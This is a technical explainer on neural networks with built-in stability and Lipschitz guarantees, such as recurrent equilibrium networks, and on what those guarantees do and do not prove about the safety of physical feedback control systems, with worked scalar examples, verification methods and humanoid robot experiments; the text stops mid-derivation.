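# What built-in stability guarantees of neural networks imply for the safety of physical control systems

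## Feedback loops and networks with built-in guarantees

A control system keeps a physical process close to some desired behaviour by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. Cruise control does this for a car's speed and an autopilot for an aircraft's attitude. Engineers now use neural networks in such systems, sometimes to compute the corrections and sometimes to model the process, because a network can learn relations that nobody has managed to write down as equations. But an ordinary trained network has no known limit on how strongly its output reacts to a small change in its input, which is a problem when that output moves a machine.

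Over the past decade, researchers have designed networks whose structure enforces a mathematical property, such as limited sensitivity or stability, whatever weights training produces. Such a built-in guarantee is a certificate, meaning a proved statement about a specified system under stated assumptions. Because that system is the network alone, showing that the physical machine is safe takes considerable further work.

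### Plant, controller and closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. It includes the actuators that act on it, such as motors and valves, and the sensors that measure it. The controller is the rule that turns measurements into commands. In a tutorial on the field, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, use a general description that, with time running in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, comes to this:

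x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = h(x(t), v(t))

u(t) = π(y(t), r(t))

The state x contains the numbers that specify the plant's condition, such as positions and speeds. The controller π receives the measurement y and a target r and issues the command u. The disturbance w represents influences the controller does not set, such as a gust of wind, and v is sensor noise.

A controller and a plant form a closed loop when each one's output feeds the other. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) uses the centrifugal governor of a steam engine as an example. When the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outward and a linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine again. The governor works without anyone knowing the load in advance. Feedback makes a system less sensitive to disturbances and to variation in its own components, which is why it is so widely used. But it also carries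 sensor noise into the plant, and it can create new oscillation or runaway motion.

A feedback loop can be unstable even when every part is stable by itself. Take a plant x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t), whose state halves at each step when the command is zero, and a controller u(t) = −2 x(t), which has no memory and therefore no internal state that could grow. Together they give x(t+1) = −1.5 x(t). A state of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4. Each correction has the right sign but is too large, so the state overshoots zero and ends up farther from it than before.

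Lag can destabilize a feedback loop, just as excess strength can. To see why, Åström and Murray cut the loop at one point, inject a sine wave there and look at what comes back. If the wave returns with the same size and the same timing, it can sustain itself after the loop is closed again. A loop can be stable even when such a wave returns larger, and their book gives an example in which one comes back twelve times as large. The full stability test, due to Harry Nyquist, uses all frequencies together.

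Two standard safety allowances come out of this picture. Write L(iω) for the response of the cut loop to a sine wave of frequency ω: the size of this complex number is the amplification and its angle is the shift in timing. By convention L leaves out the sign reversal of corrective feedback, so the self-sustaining case is L(iω) = −1. The gain margin is

g = 1 / |L(iω₁)|, where ω₁ is the frequency at which the angle of L reaches −180°.

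It is the factor by which the loop's amplification can rise before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is

φ = 180° + (angle of L(iω₂)), where ω₂ is the frequency at which |L| = 1.

The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that a feedback loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. For a loop of three identical lags with an amplification of 3, Åström and Murray calculate a gain margin of 2.67 and a phase margin of 41.7°. Multiplying the amplification by 2.67, from 3 to 8, therefore brings this loop to the edge of instability, even though each lag is stable on its own.

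They regard gain margins of 2 to 5 and phase margins of 30° to 60° as reasonable. Good values of both are not quite enough, because small changes in gain and phase can occur together. One of their examples has a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70° but still oscillates badly after a step change in its target.

### Properties that apply to nonlinear systems

Gain and phase margins depend on how linear systems respond to sine waves. A neural network is nonlinear, so its certificates use other measures, most of which compare two inputs or two runs of the same system.

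The simplest is the Lipschitz bound. A function f has Lipschitz bound γ if

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ γ ‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b.

The output never changes by more than γ times the change in the input. Here ‖·‖ is the size of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares.

A system with memory needs a measure of whole signals. Let ‖u‖_T be the square root of the sum of |u(t)|² from time 0 to time T. In the definitions that Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *React to Surprises*, a paper on stable neural controllers, a system has finite gain if there is a number γ such that

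‖y‖_T ≤ γ ‖u‖_T + κ(x(0)) for every input signal u and every T.

The size of the whole output signal is at most γ times the size of the whole input signal, plus a term κ that depends only on the starting state. The smallest γ that works is the gain. Applied to the differences between two runs, the same inequality is a Lipschitz bound for a system with memory. For a network whose output is zero when its input is zero, a Lipschitz bound is also a bound on the gain. *LipKernel* (2024), a paper on image-processing networks with Lipschitz bounds, points out that stability proofs for loops with a neural component often need such a bound. The best-known of these proofs uses the small-gain condition, under which a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below one.

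Contraction concerns the state. A system is contracting if any two runs a and b with the same inputs satisfy

|xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)| ≤ β αᵗ |xᵃ(0) − xᵇ(0)|, with 0 ≤ α < 1.

Runs that start in different states converge exponentially. The rate α sets how fast, and the overshoot β limits how far apart they may drift first. With α = 0.9 and β = 3, the bound allows a gap of about 1.05 times the starting gap after ten steps (3 × 0.9¹⁰) and about 1.5 percent of it after fifty.

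*Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, traces the idea of contraction to Banach's work on fixed points, though its use for dynamical systems is more recent. Older theory mostly concerns whether a system returns to one known resting point. Barbara and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a learned controller, which has to work across many operating conditions, including some that were not in its training data.

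Contraction alone does not determine how strongly a system reacts to its inputs, and *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a paper on robot control, explicitly distinguishes the two properties. The system x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 100 u(t) is contracting with α = 0.5 and β = 1, but a constant input error of 0.01 eventually shifts its state by 2.

The last definition is a family that includes several of these properties. A system satisfies an incremental integral quadratic constraint if, for any two runs,

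σ(Δu(0), Δy(0)) + … + σ(Δu(T), Δy(T)) ≥ −κ(xᵃ(0), xᵇ(0)) for every T.

Here Δu and Δy are the differences between the two runs' inputs and outputs, σ is a quadratic function that the designer picks, and κ is zero when the two starting states coincide. Under the constraint, the running total of σ never falls below a bound that depends only on the two starting states. With σ = γ²|Δu|² − |Δy|², the constraint amounts to a Lipschitz bound of γ. Other choices of σ give incremental versions of passivity, a property related to energy exchange that roboticists use for machines in contact with their surroundings.

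### How a network gets its guarantee

A network trained without constraints is hard to check afterwards. Computing its exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers, as Wang and Manchester (2023) note in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, so no known method is both exact and fast for large networks. Multiplying the bounds of the individual layers is quick but often greatly overestimates the constant. Solving an optimization problem with matrix constraints gives a tighter bound, but enforcing those constraints during training became a bottleneck at around a thousand neurons.

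Another option is to penalise large sensitivity in the training objective. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that this gives no guarantee, because the penalty pushes the weights towards the permitted set without ensuring that they reach it.

A direct parameterization avoids the problem by having the training algorithm adjust a vector θ of N unconstrained numbers, which a fixed smooth formula converts into the weights. The designer chooses the formula so that every θ produces weights with the desired property. For example, a single linear layer can use V/‖V‖ as its weights, where V is any nonzero matrix and ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector. The layer then has Lipschitz bound 1 whatever V is. A chain of such layers, with the usual activation functions between them, also has bound 1, and rescaling the input or output changes the bound to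 any chosen γ. Wang and Manchester handle each linear part together with its activation function, in what they call a sandwich layer. Their construction covers every feedforward network that passes the tighter matrix test, so it is no more restrictive than that test.

For networks with memory the main example is the recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, which Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) introduced in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*. A REN carries a state from one step to the next. Within each step its neuron outputs w solve an equation that has w on both sides,

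w = σ(D w + C x + E u + b),

where σ is now the activation function, x the network's own state and u its input. The solution is an equilibrium, hence the name. A REN is contracting if a certain matrix that depends on its weights is positive definite, which is the matrix counterpart of a positive number. So Revay and colleagues begin with that matrix. They take a free matrix X, form XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity, which is positive definite for any X at all, and work backwards to the weights. The resulting class is broad, and includes all stable linear systems and ordinary deep feedforward networks. The designer can also prescribe a Lipschitz bound or another incremental constraint. That option is worth having: every contracting REN has some finite Lipschitz bound, but a finite bound can still be enormous.

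The guarantee comes entirely from the formula, so it does not depend on the data, the training objective or the optimizer. Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2026) make this independence a design requirement in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, their extension of RENs. The guarantee holds before training, after a failed training run, and even when θ is drawn at random, which Revay and colleagues suggest as a way to generate stable systems. For the same reason, it is not evidence that the network has learned its task. Brau and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers, where a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, even though the prediction may be confidently wrong.

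### A plant for hand calculation

Most of the questions about physical safety already appear in a plant with a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Think of x as the distance from a desired operating point. With no command and no disturbance the distance grows by 20 percent per step, and after ten steps it is about six times as large. Now apply the feedback u(t) = −k x(t). The closed loop is

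x(t+1) = (1.2 − k) x(t) + w(t),

and without disturbance x(t) = (1.2 − k)ᵗ x(0). This shrinks to zero from every starting point exactly when |1.2 − k| < 1, that is, when k lies strictly between 0.2 and 2.2. At k = 0.2 the state stays where it is, and at k = 2.2 it flips sign forever without shrinking. Outside the range it grows, steadily on the weak side and in widening swings on the strong side.

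Inside the range, the loop is contracting with rate α = |1.2 − k| and overshoot β = 1. Its gain from disturbance to state is 1/(1 − α), so stable choices of k can differ a lot in how much they amplify disturbances. With k = 0.7, the rate is 0.5 and the gain is 2. With k = 0.3, the rate is 0.9 and the gain is 10. The gain margin has an upper and a lower limit. Starting from k = 0.7, the loop tolerates an increase in the feedback by a factor of just under 3.1, or a reduction to just above 0.29 of its design value. The lower limit exists because this plant is unstable without feedback, so weakening the controller can also destabilize the loop.

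The rule u = −k x is also about the smallest network possible, with one weight and no activation function. A built-in Lipschitz bound of 1 restricts k to the interval from −1 to 1, which includes both k = 0.7, which stabilizes the plant, and k = −1, which multiplies the state by 2.2 at every step.

### Where the physical system can differ from the proof

The range from 0.2 to 2.2 is exact for the equation, but a real machine follows its equation only approximately. Schoellig and colleagues say the stability analysis must include the learned model's error, either as a disturbance of limited size or as a probability distribution. In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati and Aouf (2026) still count unmodelled dynamics, nonlinearities and time delays as a fundamental challenge in verifying neural controllers. The differences between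 a machine and its equation are of five kinds.

1. The model can be wrong. If the true coefficient is 1.5 instead of 1.2, the stabilizing range moves to 0.5 < k < 2.5, and the choice k = 0.3, stable on paper, lets the state grow by 20 percent per step.
2. The model can leave out dynamics. A motor takes time to build up torque, a long robot arm bends, and a measurement reaches the controller after a delay.
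3. Actuators have limits. A motor that receives a command beyond its maximum delivers only the maximum, a condition that engineers call saturation.
4. Conditions can change after the design is finished. A drone picks up a load, for example, or a bearing wears.
5. The implementation can depart from the mathematics. Computers round numbers and sometimes miss deadlines. In a general REN, a program also solves the equilibrium equation by repeated approximation, and if it stops early, the command that reaches the actuator is not quite the output of the network in the proof.

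## Identify what the certificate covers

Any of these differences can invalidate a proof about the plant, and a built-in guarantee is not by itself such a proof. Anyone using the guarantee needs to know which system it describes, which input and output it relates, which norm measures them, which states it covers and how long it holds.

Revay and colleagues prove a Lipschitz guarantee for recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) that relates the network's whole input signal to its whole output signal. It holds for every pair of input sequences, any starting state shared by both sequences, and every time horizon. The guarantee covers only the network, not any motor, joint or vehicle it controls.

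A safety proof can describe a vehicle that behaves differently from the one being controlled. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car in a single lane never hits the car ahead or behind, however long the trip, if its controller obeys certain constraints. Their proof used a written specification in which the brake command always slows a moving car. In the simulator that came with the specification, the same command lowered a target speed by one notch. A car moving at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up when told to brake, because its new target would be 15. The proof was correct but did not apply to the simulator's default settings. Prebet and colleagues then trained a new network that could brake directly, but it was also unsafe. Their analysis produced 538 examples of unsafe behaviour in the default environment.

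The input and output need the same care, because a network's output is often not the physical quantity of interest. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, used a common arrangement on a humanoid robot. The network issues target angles for the joints fifty times a second, and a fixed servo turns them into torque:

τ = K_p (q_des − q) − K_d q̇

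Here q is the measured joint angle, q̇ its speed and q_des the target. A Lipschitz bound on the network limits how much the target changes when the observation changes. Someone who pushes the robot's arm feels a different quantity, the change in torque per change in angle. For a single joint, the formula that He and Nakamura derive for this stiffness comes to

K_eq ≈ K_p (1 − α J),

where J is the network's sensitivity to that joint's angle and α is a scale factor, 0.25 on their robot. If the network ignores the angle, J is zero and the joint is exactly as stiff as the servo. Tightening the bound on J therefore pushes the joint towards the servo's stiffness and can never make it softer than that. A soft joint needs a network that reacts: J = 2 halves the stiffness. But a Lipschitz bound of 2 also permits J = −2, which raises the stiffness by half.

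The norm determines how much error a Lipschitz bound allows in a single motor's command. Suppose a network for twelve leg joints has a bound of 1 in the Euclidean norm, and each of its twelve angle readings is off by 0.1 radian. The combined input error is 0.1 × √12, or about 0.35, and the bound allows an error of that size in one joint's command. The bound also depends on the units. Training code usually divides each input by its standard deviation, and if that deviation is 0.1, a bound of 1 on the rescaled input is a bound of 10 in physical units. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), a study of a network that chooses antibiotic doses, avoids this problem by including the rescaling in its specification, so the verified properties refer to clinical units.

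A certificate covers every state in a stated set, whereas a training penalty only samples some states. *DAMP* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, describes a penalty on the average squared sensitivity of the policy (strictly, of the log-probability of its actions) over states from its training runs. That average can be 1 even if the squared sensitivity is 100 at one state in a hundred and zero at the rest, and it doesn't limit the sensitivity at states the robot never visited.

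### A controller, a model or a component

A certified network can be the controller, a model of the plant or one component of a larger controller. The same certificate has different consequences in each role.

A network controller with a Lipschitz bound can still fail to stabilize the plant. Each policy below satisfies a bound of 1, and the plant is again x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t).

| Policy | Closed loop | State after ten steps, starting from 1 |
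|---|---|---|
| u = −x | x(t+1) = 0.2 x(t) | 0.0000001 |
| u = 0 | x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) | 6.2 |
| u = +x | x(t+1) = 2.2 x(t) | about 2,656 |

Only the first policy stabilizes the plant. The bound limits the size of the reaction but not its direction, and the state grows even under u = 0, the least sensitive policy.

Tightening the bound makes matters worse. Let the policy be any memoryless function with Lipschitz bound γ, linear or not, and let Δx be the gap between two runs. The plant multiplies the gap by 1.2, and the policy can take back at most γ|Δx|, so

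|Δx(t+1)| ≥ (1.2 − γ) |Δx(t)|.

If γ is below 0.2, the factor exceeds 1 and the gap between the two runs keeps growing. With γ = 0.15, it grows by at least 5 percent per step. Requiring a bound below 0.2 for safety therefore excludes every policy that works. He and Nakamura found a similar limit on their humanoid. With a single bound for all directions, 2.0 was close to the smallest value they could use, and lower values led to instability.

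Contraction does not settle the matter either. In the earlier example of two stable parts that form an unstable loop, the controller had no state of its own. Now give the plant a state x and the controller a state y, and let each feed the other:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + x(t)

Each system alone is contracting with rate 0.5 and no overshoot. Together they form a linear system with eigenvalues 1.5 and −0.5, so x and y both grow by 50 percent per step if they start equal, and both halve and change sign at each step if they start equal and opposite. A test started from x = 1 and y = −1 would therefore show the loop settling quickly. From x = 1 and y = −0.9, the state also shrinks at first, but the average of x and y grows from 0.05 to about 2.9 in ten steps.

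A contracting network is often a better model of the plant than an unconstrained one. Revay and colleagues point out that a model fitted to data can easily be unstable even when the system that produced the data is stable. Constraining the model to be stable builds in correct knowledge about such a system, but it does harm if the plant is unstable.

Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 1.02 x(t), which is slightly unstable, and the designer requires the model to contract at a rate of 0.99 or faster. The best available fit is x(t+1) = 0.99 x(t). Its one-step error is 3 percent of the state, which sensor noise could easily hide. After 100 steps, the model's state has shrunk to 0.37 of its starting value, while the plant's has grown by a factor of 7.2. More data would not help, because the constraint rules out a coefficient of 1.02. The error also affects control. The weak feedback u = −0.01 x multiplies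 the state by 0.98 per step in the model and by 1.01 in the plant, so the model's closed loop settles and the real one does not. The stability certificate is true of the model but does not cover the plant. Comparing long simulations with measured runs would expose the problem, which single-step comparisons might miss.

As a component, a network can have a certificate that decides the stability of the loop, because other parts of the controller supply what the bound leaves open. Take the plant with coefficient 1.2 again and add the network's output g(x) to a base controller, meaning an existing controller that already stabilizes the plant:

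u(t) = −1.2 x(t) + g(x(t)), which gives x(t+1) = g(x(t)).

If g has a built-in Lipschitz bound of 0.9, the closed loop is contracting with rate 0.9 whatever the network's weights are. The direction of the correction now comes from the base controller. The conclusion also depends on the real plant's coefficient being 1.2.

More general designs use a Youla parameter. This system receives the innovations, which are the differences between the measured outputs and those a model predicts, and adds its own output to the base controller's command. It can be any stable system, so Revay and colleagues use a REN. In the classical linear theory they extend, this form represents every controller that stabilizes the given plant.

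Another component is the observer, which estimates the plant's state from its measurements. If an observer is contracting, estimates that start from different initial guesses converge to each other. They converge to the plant's true state only if the plant's true trajectory is also a possible trajectory of the observer. For example, the rule x̂(t+1) = 0.5 x̂(t) is contracting but useless, because it ignores the measurements. Revay and colleagues therefore look for a contracting system that also reproduces the plant's trajectories. Their network is contracting by construction, but it has to learn to match the plant from training data.

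### From network analysis to proofs about the loop

Researchers who verify neural networks distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop verification. Open-loop verification examines the network in isolation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a contest between verification programs, gives the example of classifying noisy images correctly. Closed-loop verification treats the network as the controller of a dynamic system, such as a car that must keep its distance "over some time horizon".

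Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, argue that open-loop analysis alone cannot establish that a controlled system is safe, because it omits the feedback through the physics. The scalar plant x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) confirms this. The policy u = −x stabilizes it. If the actuator is reversed, the plant becomes x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − u(t), and the same policy multiplies the state by 2.2 at every step. Open-loop analysis gives the same results in both cases because the network is the same.

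Most closed-loop tools compute reachable sets. They start from a set of initial states, find a set that contains every possible next state, repeat this for a fixed number of steps and check that no set touches an unsafe region. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains that the network's output affects its next input, so any overestimate compounds over time. For the scalar plant with u = −0.7x and a starting state between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But a tool that bounds the plant's term, 1.2x, and the controller's term, −0.7x, separately must allow for a next state anywhere between −1.9 and 1.9. After ten steps its estimate extends to about 613, although the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

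Better tools analyze the plant and the network together. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a new program of this kind on twelve standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and horizons of 10 to 50 steps. It solved ten, certifying six of the eight problems in which the required property holds and computing reachable sets for the four in which it does not. None of the six programs in their comparison solved a 12-state quadrotor problem or a 4-state spacecraft docking problem. The computed sets are larger than the true ones, so a safe system can give an inconclusive result. A positive result applies to a discrete-time model of the plant, for the stated starting states and number of steps.

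A safety proof that covers only a limited time can be acceptable for a manoeuvre that ends. Teuber and colleagues object that such a proof is often too weak for equipment in continuous use. For example, the safety of an adaptive cruise control should not depend on how long the trip is. Their method proves safety for unbounded time.

1. They begin with a proof about the physics in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for systems that combine programs with differential equations. It establishes that a broad set of permitted commands keeps the system safe forever. For cruise control, full braking is always permitted, and other commands are permitted when the gap and the speeds allow.
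2. From this proof they derive a formula that determines, for each state, which commands are permitted.
3. An open-loop verifier then checks that the network's output satisfies the formula in every state of an invariant set, a set that the closed loop never leaves.

The last step is therefore open-loop analysis again, but the plant now determines which property to check. Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. They examined eight possible previous advisories with the other aircraft in level flight. They proved the network's next advice safe after two of them and found counterexamples after the other six. In one counterexample, the network tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and a near collision follows six seconds later. They also trained a controller to steer a Zeppelin in wind. It performed very well on average but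 was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, which they discovered only through verification.

Sirman and colleagues show how simple the required network property can be. Their network f sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Let c be the concentration in the blood when the network chooses a dose, m the peak rise per unit of dose and C the safe limit. The network has to satisfy

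c + m f(c) ≤ C for every c between 0 and C.

The time between doses must be at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. Every earlier dose is then already wearing off when the next one arrives, so the concentration stays below C until the following decision, when the same argument applies. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, confirmed that this works for any number of doses. The result holds for a model that treats the body as a single volume. It covers only overdose, so a network that prescribed almost nothing would also satisfy it.

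These two cases show why network certificates are still useful. A proof about the loop needs some fact about the network, which an open-loop tool or a built-in guarantee can supply. In the loop of two contracting systems above, for instance, the plant x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + y(t) has a gain of 2 from y to x, so by the small-gain condition any stable controller with a gain below 0.5 gives a stable loop. The controller in the example has a gain of 2. Multiplying its input by 0.2 reduces that gain to 0.4 and the loop's larger eigenvalue from 1.5 to about 0.95, which makes the loop stable.

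A designer who builds the limit of 0.5 into the network can retrain it as often as necessary without repeating the proof. Revay and colleagues chose incremental quadratic constraints for RENs partly because many standard methods for connected systems use constraints of that form. But the limit has to come from an analysis of the plant. The scalar plant with coefficient 1.2 has no finite gain until a base controller stabilizes it, so the small-gain condition gives no usable limit for the plant without that controller.

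### Lipschitz-constrained policies on humanoid robots

Robotics researchers also limit the sensitivity of walking policies to keep real robots from vibrating. Many simulators let a motor change its torque instantly, so a policy trained in one may come to depend on rapid changes that a real motor cannot follow.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, built a Lipschitz bound into a policy for TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid. They rescaled each layer's weights to V/‖V‖, as in the earlier example, and multiplied the last layer by a chosen coefficient, which sets the network's nominal bound. They estimated ‖V‖ iteratively from below, so the actual bound can be slightly looser than the nominal one.

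On the TOCABI robot, an unregularized policy vibrated and failed to walk. The bounded policy, with a coefficient of 0.2, walked without visible vibration in five-second tests. In forward walking, its torque changed by an average of 7.4 newton-metres between steps, compared with 16.3 for a policy that Shin and colleagues trained with a sensitivity penalty, although the values varied widely within each method. The two methods were about equal when the robot walked and turned at once. The bounded policy followed speed commands less accurately, with about twice the squared error of the penalized policy in forward walking. A coefficient of 1.0 gave jittery motion in simulation, and at 0.1 the policy failed to learn.

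He and Nakamura wanted a compliant robot, meaning one that gives way when pushed. Because a plain Lipschitz bound cannot make a joint softer than its servo, they penalized the combined stiffness K_eq above a chosen limit. When they dropped a 2.5-kilogram weight tied to the robot's hand, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a policy without the penalty. On soft pads, the body's measured rotation fell by about half.

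The stiffness ceiling was less reliable. In simulation, with a steady load on the hand, a ceiling of 1,000 newtons per metre gave a measured stiffness of about 1,000, but a ceiling of 200 gave about 400. The setting influenced the robot's behaviour but did not strictly limit it, as expected of a penalty. The method also does not account for the policy's sensitivity to joint speeds or constrain damping.

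A smooth policy does not necessarily keep a robot within its physical limits either. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) compares several training methods in simulation. At least one lower-body joint exceeded a chosen acceleration limit in 2.09 percent of time steps with a Lipschitz-constrained policy, 5.10 percent with a policy that had only a basic smoothness reward, and 0.16 percent with a policy that had stronger smoothness rewards but no Lipschitz constraint. The comparison is a little unfair to the Lipschitz-constrained policy, because the limits came from the paper's proposed method and that policy was not trained against them. The results still show that limiting a network's sensitivity does not ensure that joints stay within their acceleration limits.

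These experiments measured smoothness, compliance and tracking on particular robots for limited periods, and none of them proved a closed loop stable. Simulation predicted some of the results poorly. In the simulated tests by Shin and colleagues, the unregularized policy followed its commands more accurately than the three regularized policies tested alongside it, yet it was the one that could not walk on the real robot. They found that simulated speeds, accelerations and torque changes did not always reveal whether a policy would vibrate, so they had to test for vibration on the physical robot.

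## Prove the whole loop stable with a margin for model error

There are three main ways to certify the loop by combining a network's certificate with facts about the plant, and each requires different facts. A designer can compare the network's gain with the plant's, have the network respond only to a model's prediction errors, or analyze the plant and network together in a single stability test.

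| Method | Plant | Base controller | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-gain condition on an added network | An upper bound on the gain of the stabilized plant | Has to stabilize the real plant, unless that is already stable | None |
| Stable network acting on innovations | A model and a bound on its error | Has to stabilize the real plant, unless that is already stable | One-step prediction if the whole state is measured, otherwise a contracting observer that agrees with the model |
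| Joint analysis with matrix inequalities | Usually a linear model, with quadratic bounds on the uncertain parts | Optional, and part of the model if present | Optional, and part of the model if present |

### Compare the gains

The simplest design keeps a base controller and adds the output of a network that sees the same measurements. Roboticists call this residual learning. Let g be the gain of the stabilized plant from the added command u and the disturbance w to the state x, and let m be the gain of the network. If all norms run up to some finite time, and the starting state is zero, then

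‖x‖ ≤ g (‖u‖ + ‖w‖) and ‖u‖ ≤ m ‖x‖.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives ‖x‖ ≤ g m ‖x‖ + g ‖w‖. If g m is below one, it follows that

‖x‖ ≤ g ‖w‖ / (1 − g m),

so a finite disturbance can only produce a finite response. This is the small-gain condition, which goes back to work by George Zames in 1966. It includes a margin that is easy to read off: if g m = 0.5, the real plant's gain could be almost twice the designer's estimate without invalidating the proof.

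The small-gain condition is often much stricter than necessary. The plant with coefficient 1.2 and the base controller −0.7x together give x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t) + w(t). The gain g is 2, so the network's gain has to stay below 0.5. If the network is u = −k x, k has to be between −0.5 and 0.5, but the loop is stable for every k between −0.5 and 1.5. The condition rejects k = 0.7, for example, which would make the state settle faster. Because a gain measures the size of a reaction but not its direction, the condition also excludes helpful reactions that are as large as the smallest destabilizing one.

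### Let the network act on prediction errors

A controller that contains a model of the plant can subtract whatever the model explains and give the network only the remainder. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, study this design for plants that are stable, or that a base controller has made stable, and whose whole state the controller can measure. At each step the controller computes

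ŵ(t) = x(t) − f̂(x(t−1), u(t−1))

u(t) = M(ŵ(0), …, ŵ(t)).

Here f̂ is the model of the stabilized plant, ŵ is the innovation and M is a stable network with memory. Engineers call this internal model control because the controller contains a model of the plant. It is closely related to the Youla parameterization, with M as the Youla parameter.

If the model is exact, ŵ equals the external disturbance that acted on the plant. That disturbance does not depend on the command, so M's output never feeds back to its input. With the loop around M open, a stable network drives a stable plant, and the result is stable however large the network's gain is.

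The plant x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t) + w(t) shows how much this allows. Let M multiply each innovation by 100. A single disturbance of 1 then produces a single command of 100, and the state jumps to about 100 before halving at every step. The loop is stable, although the control is terrible. If the factor of 100 multiplied the state instead of the innovation, the state would grow about a hundredfold per step.

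Furieri and colleagues prove that, with an exact model, every controller that keeps such a plant stable can be written in this form for some stable M. If the base controller is not itself a stable system, the form still guarantees a stable loop but may leave out some good controllers.

When the sensors measure only part of the state, an observer has to supply the prediction. Barbara and colleagues assume that the plant with its base controller is contracting and has a Lipschitz bound, though the plant alone may be unstable. They assume that the observer has both properties too and reproduces the plant's undisturbed trajectories.

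*Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) uses a simpler predictor, a copy of the plant that receives the same commands but no corrections from measurements. This is safe only for a stable plant. Two copies of x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) that start 0.01 apart are 0.38 apart after twenty steps, and this growing gap would enter the network as prediction error. The paper extends the method to plants that a known controller stabilizes, but its theorem still requires the plant itself to have a finite incremental gain. For an unstable plant, the designer should either model the plant together with its base controller or use an observer that measurements correct.

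### How much model error the loop tolerates

No real model is exact, and any error lets the network's commands feed back into its own input. Furieri and colleagues work out how much of this feedback is tolerable. Δ denotes the model mismatch, the part of the plant's next state that the model gets wrong. F denotes the real stabilized plant as a map from command and disturbance to state. The first disturbance, w(0), stands for the starting state. The derivation takes five steps.

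1. The real plant obeys x = f̂(x, u) + Δ(x, u) + w. Subtracting the prediction leaves ŵ = Δ(x, u) + w, so the innovation now contains the model error as well as the disturbance.
2. By the definition of gain, ‖ŵ‖ ≤ γ(Δ)(‖x‖ + ‖u‖) + ‖w‖.
3. The real plant satisfies ‖x‖ ≤ γ(F)(‖u‖ + ‖w‖), and the network satisfies ‖u‖ ≤ γ(M)‖ŵ‖.
4. Substituting both into step 2 gives ‖ŵ‖ ≤ γ(Δ)(γ(F) + 1)γ(M)‖ŵ‖ + (γ(Δ)γ(F) + 1)‖w‖.
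5. If the factor in front of ‖ŵ‖ on the right is below one, the inequality can be solved for ‖ŵ‖, and the command and the state are then finite too.

The condition for stability is therefore

γ(M) < 1 / [γ(Δ)(γ(F) + 1)].

It is a small-gain condition for the loop that the model error creates, rather than for the whole loop of plant and controller. For a plant with γ(F) = 4 it gives these limits:

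| Mismatch γ(Δ) | Upper limit on γ(M) |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |

The ordinary small-gain condition allows a gain of 0.25 for this plant even if the model is perfect. The comparison is slightly inexact because M acts on innovations, while an ordinary added network acts on the state. It still shows how much a good model helps, and that a bad enough model doesn't help at all.

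A designer shouldn't use all of the permitted gain, because the derivation's bound on how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances rises steeply near the limit. With γ(F) = 4 and γ(Δ) = 0.1, the state is at most 4 times the disturbance when the network is off, 15 times when γ(M) = 1, and 217 times when γ(M) = 1.9. All three loops are provably stable, but few machines could survive the third if it reached its bound.

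Two numbers have to come from outside the network, and neither is easy to get. One is γ(Δ), which a designer has to estimate from data or physical limits, and which has to include effects such as an unmodelled delay. The other is γ(F), the gain of the real, unknown plant rather than of the model. The theorem assumes that γ(F) is finite, so it assumes rather than proves that the base controller stabilizes the real plant.

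Using the model's gain in place of the real one can produce a false certificate. Let the model be x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t) + w(t) while the real coefficient is 0.6, and let M multiply the innovation by a constant m. Leaving out the disturbance terms, the real loop is

x(t+1) = 0.6 x(t) + 0.1 m x(t−1).

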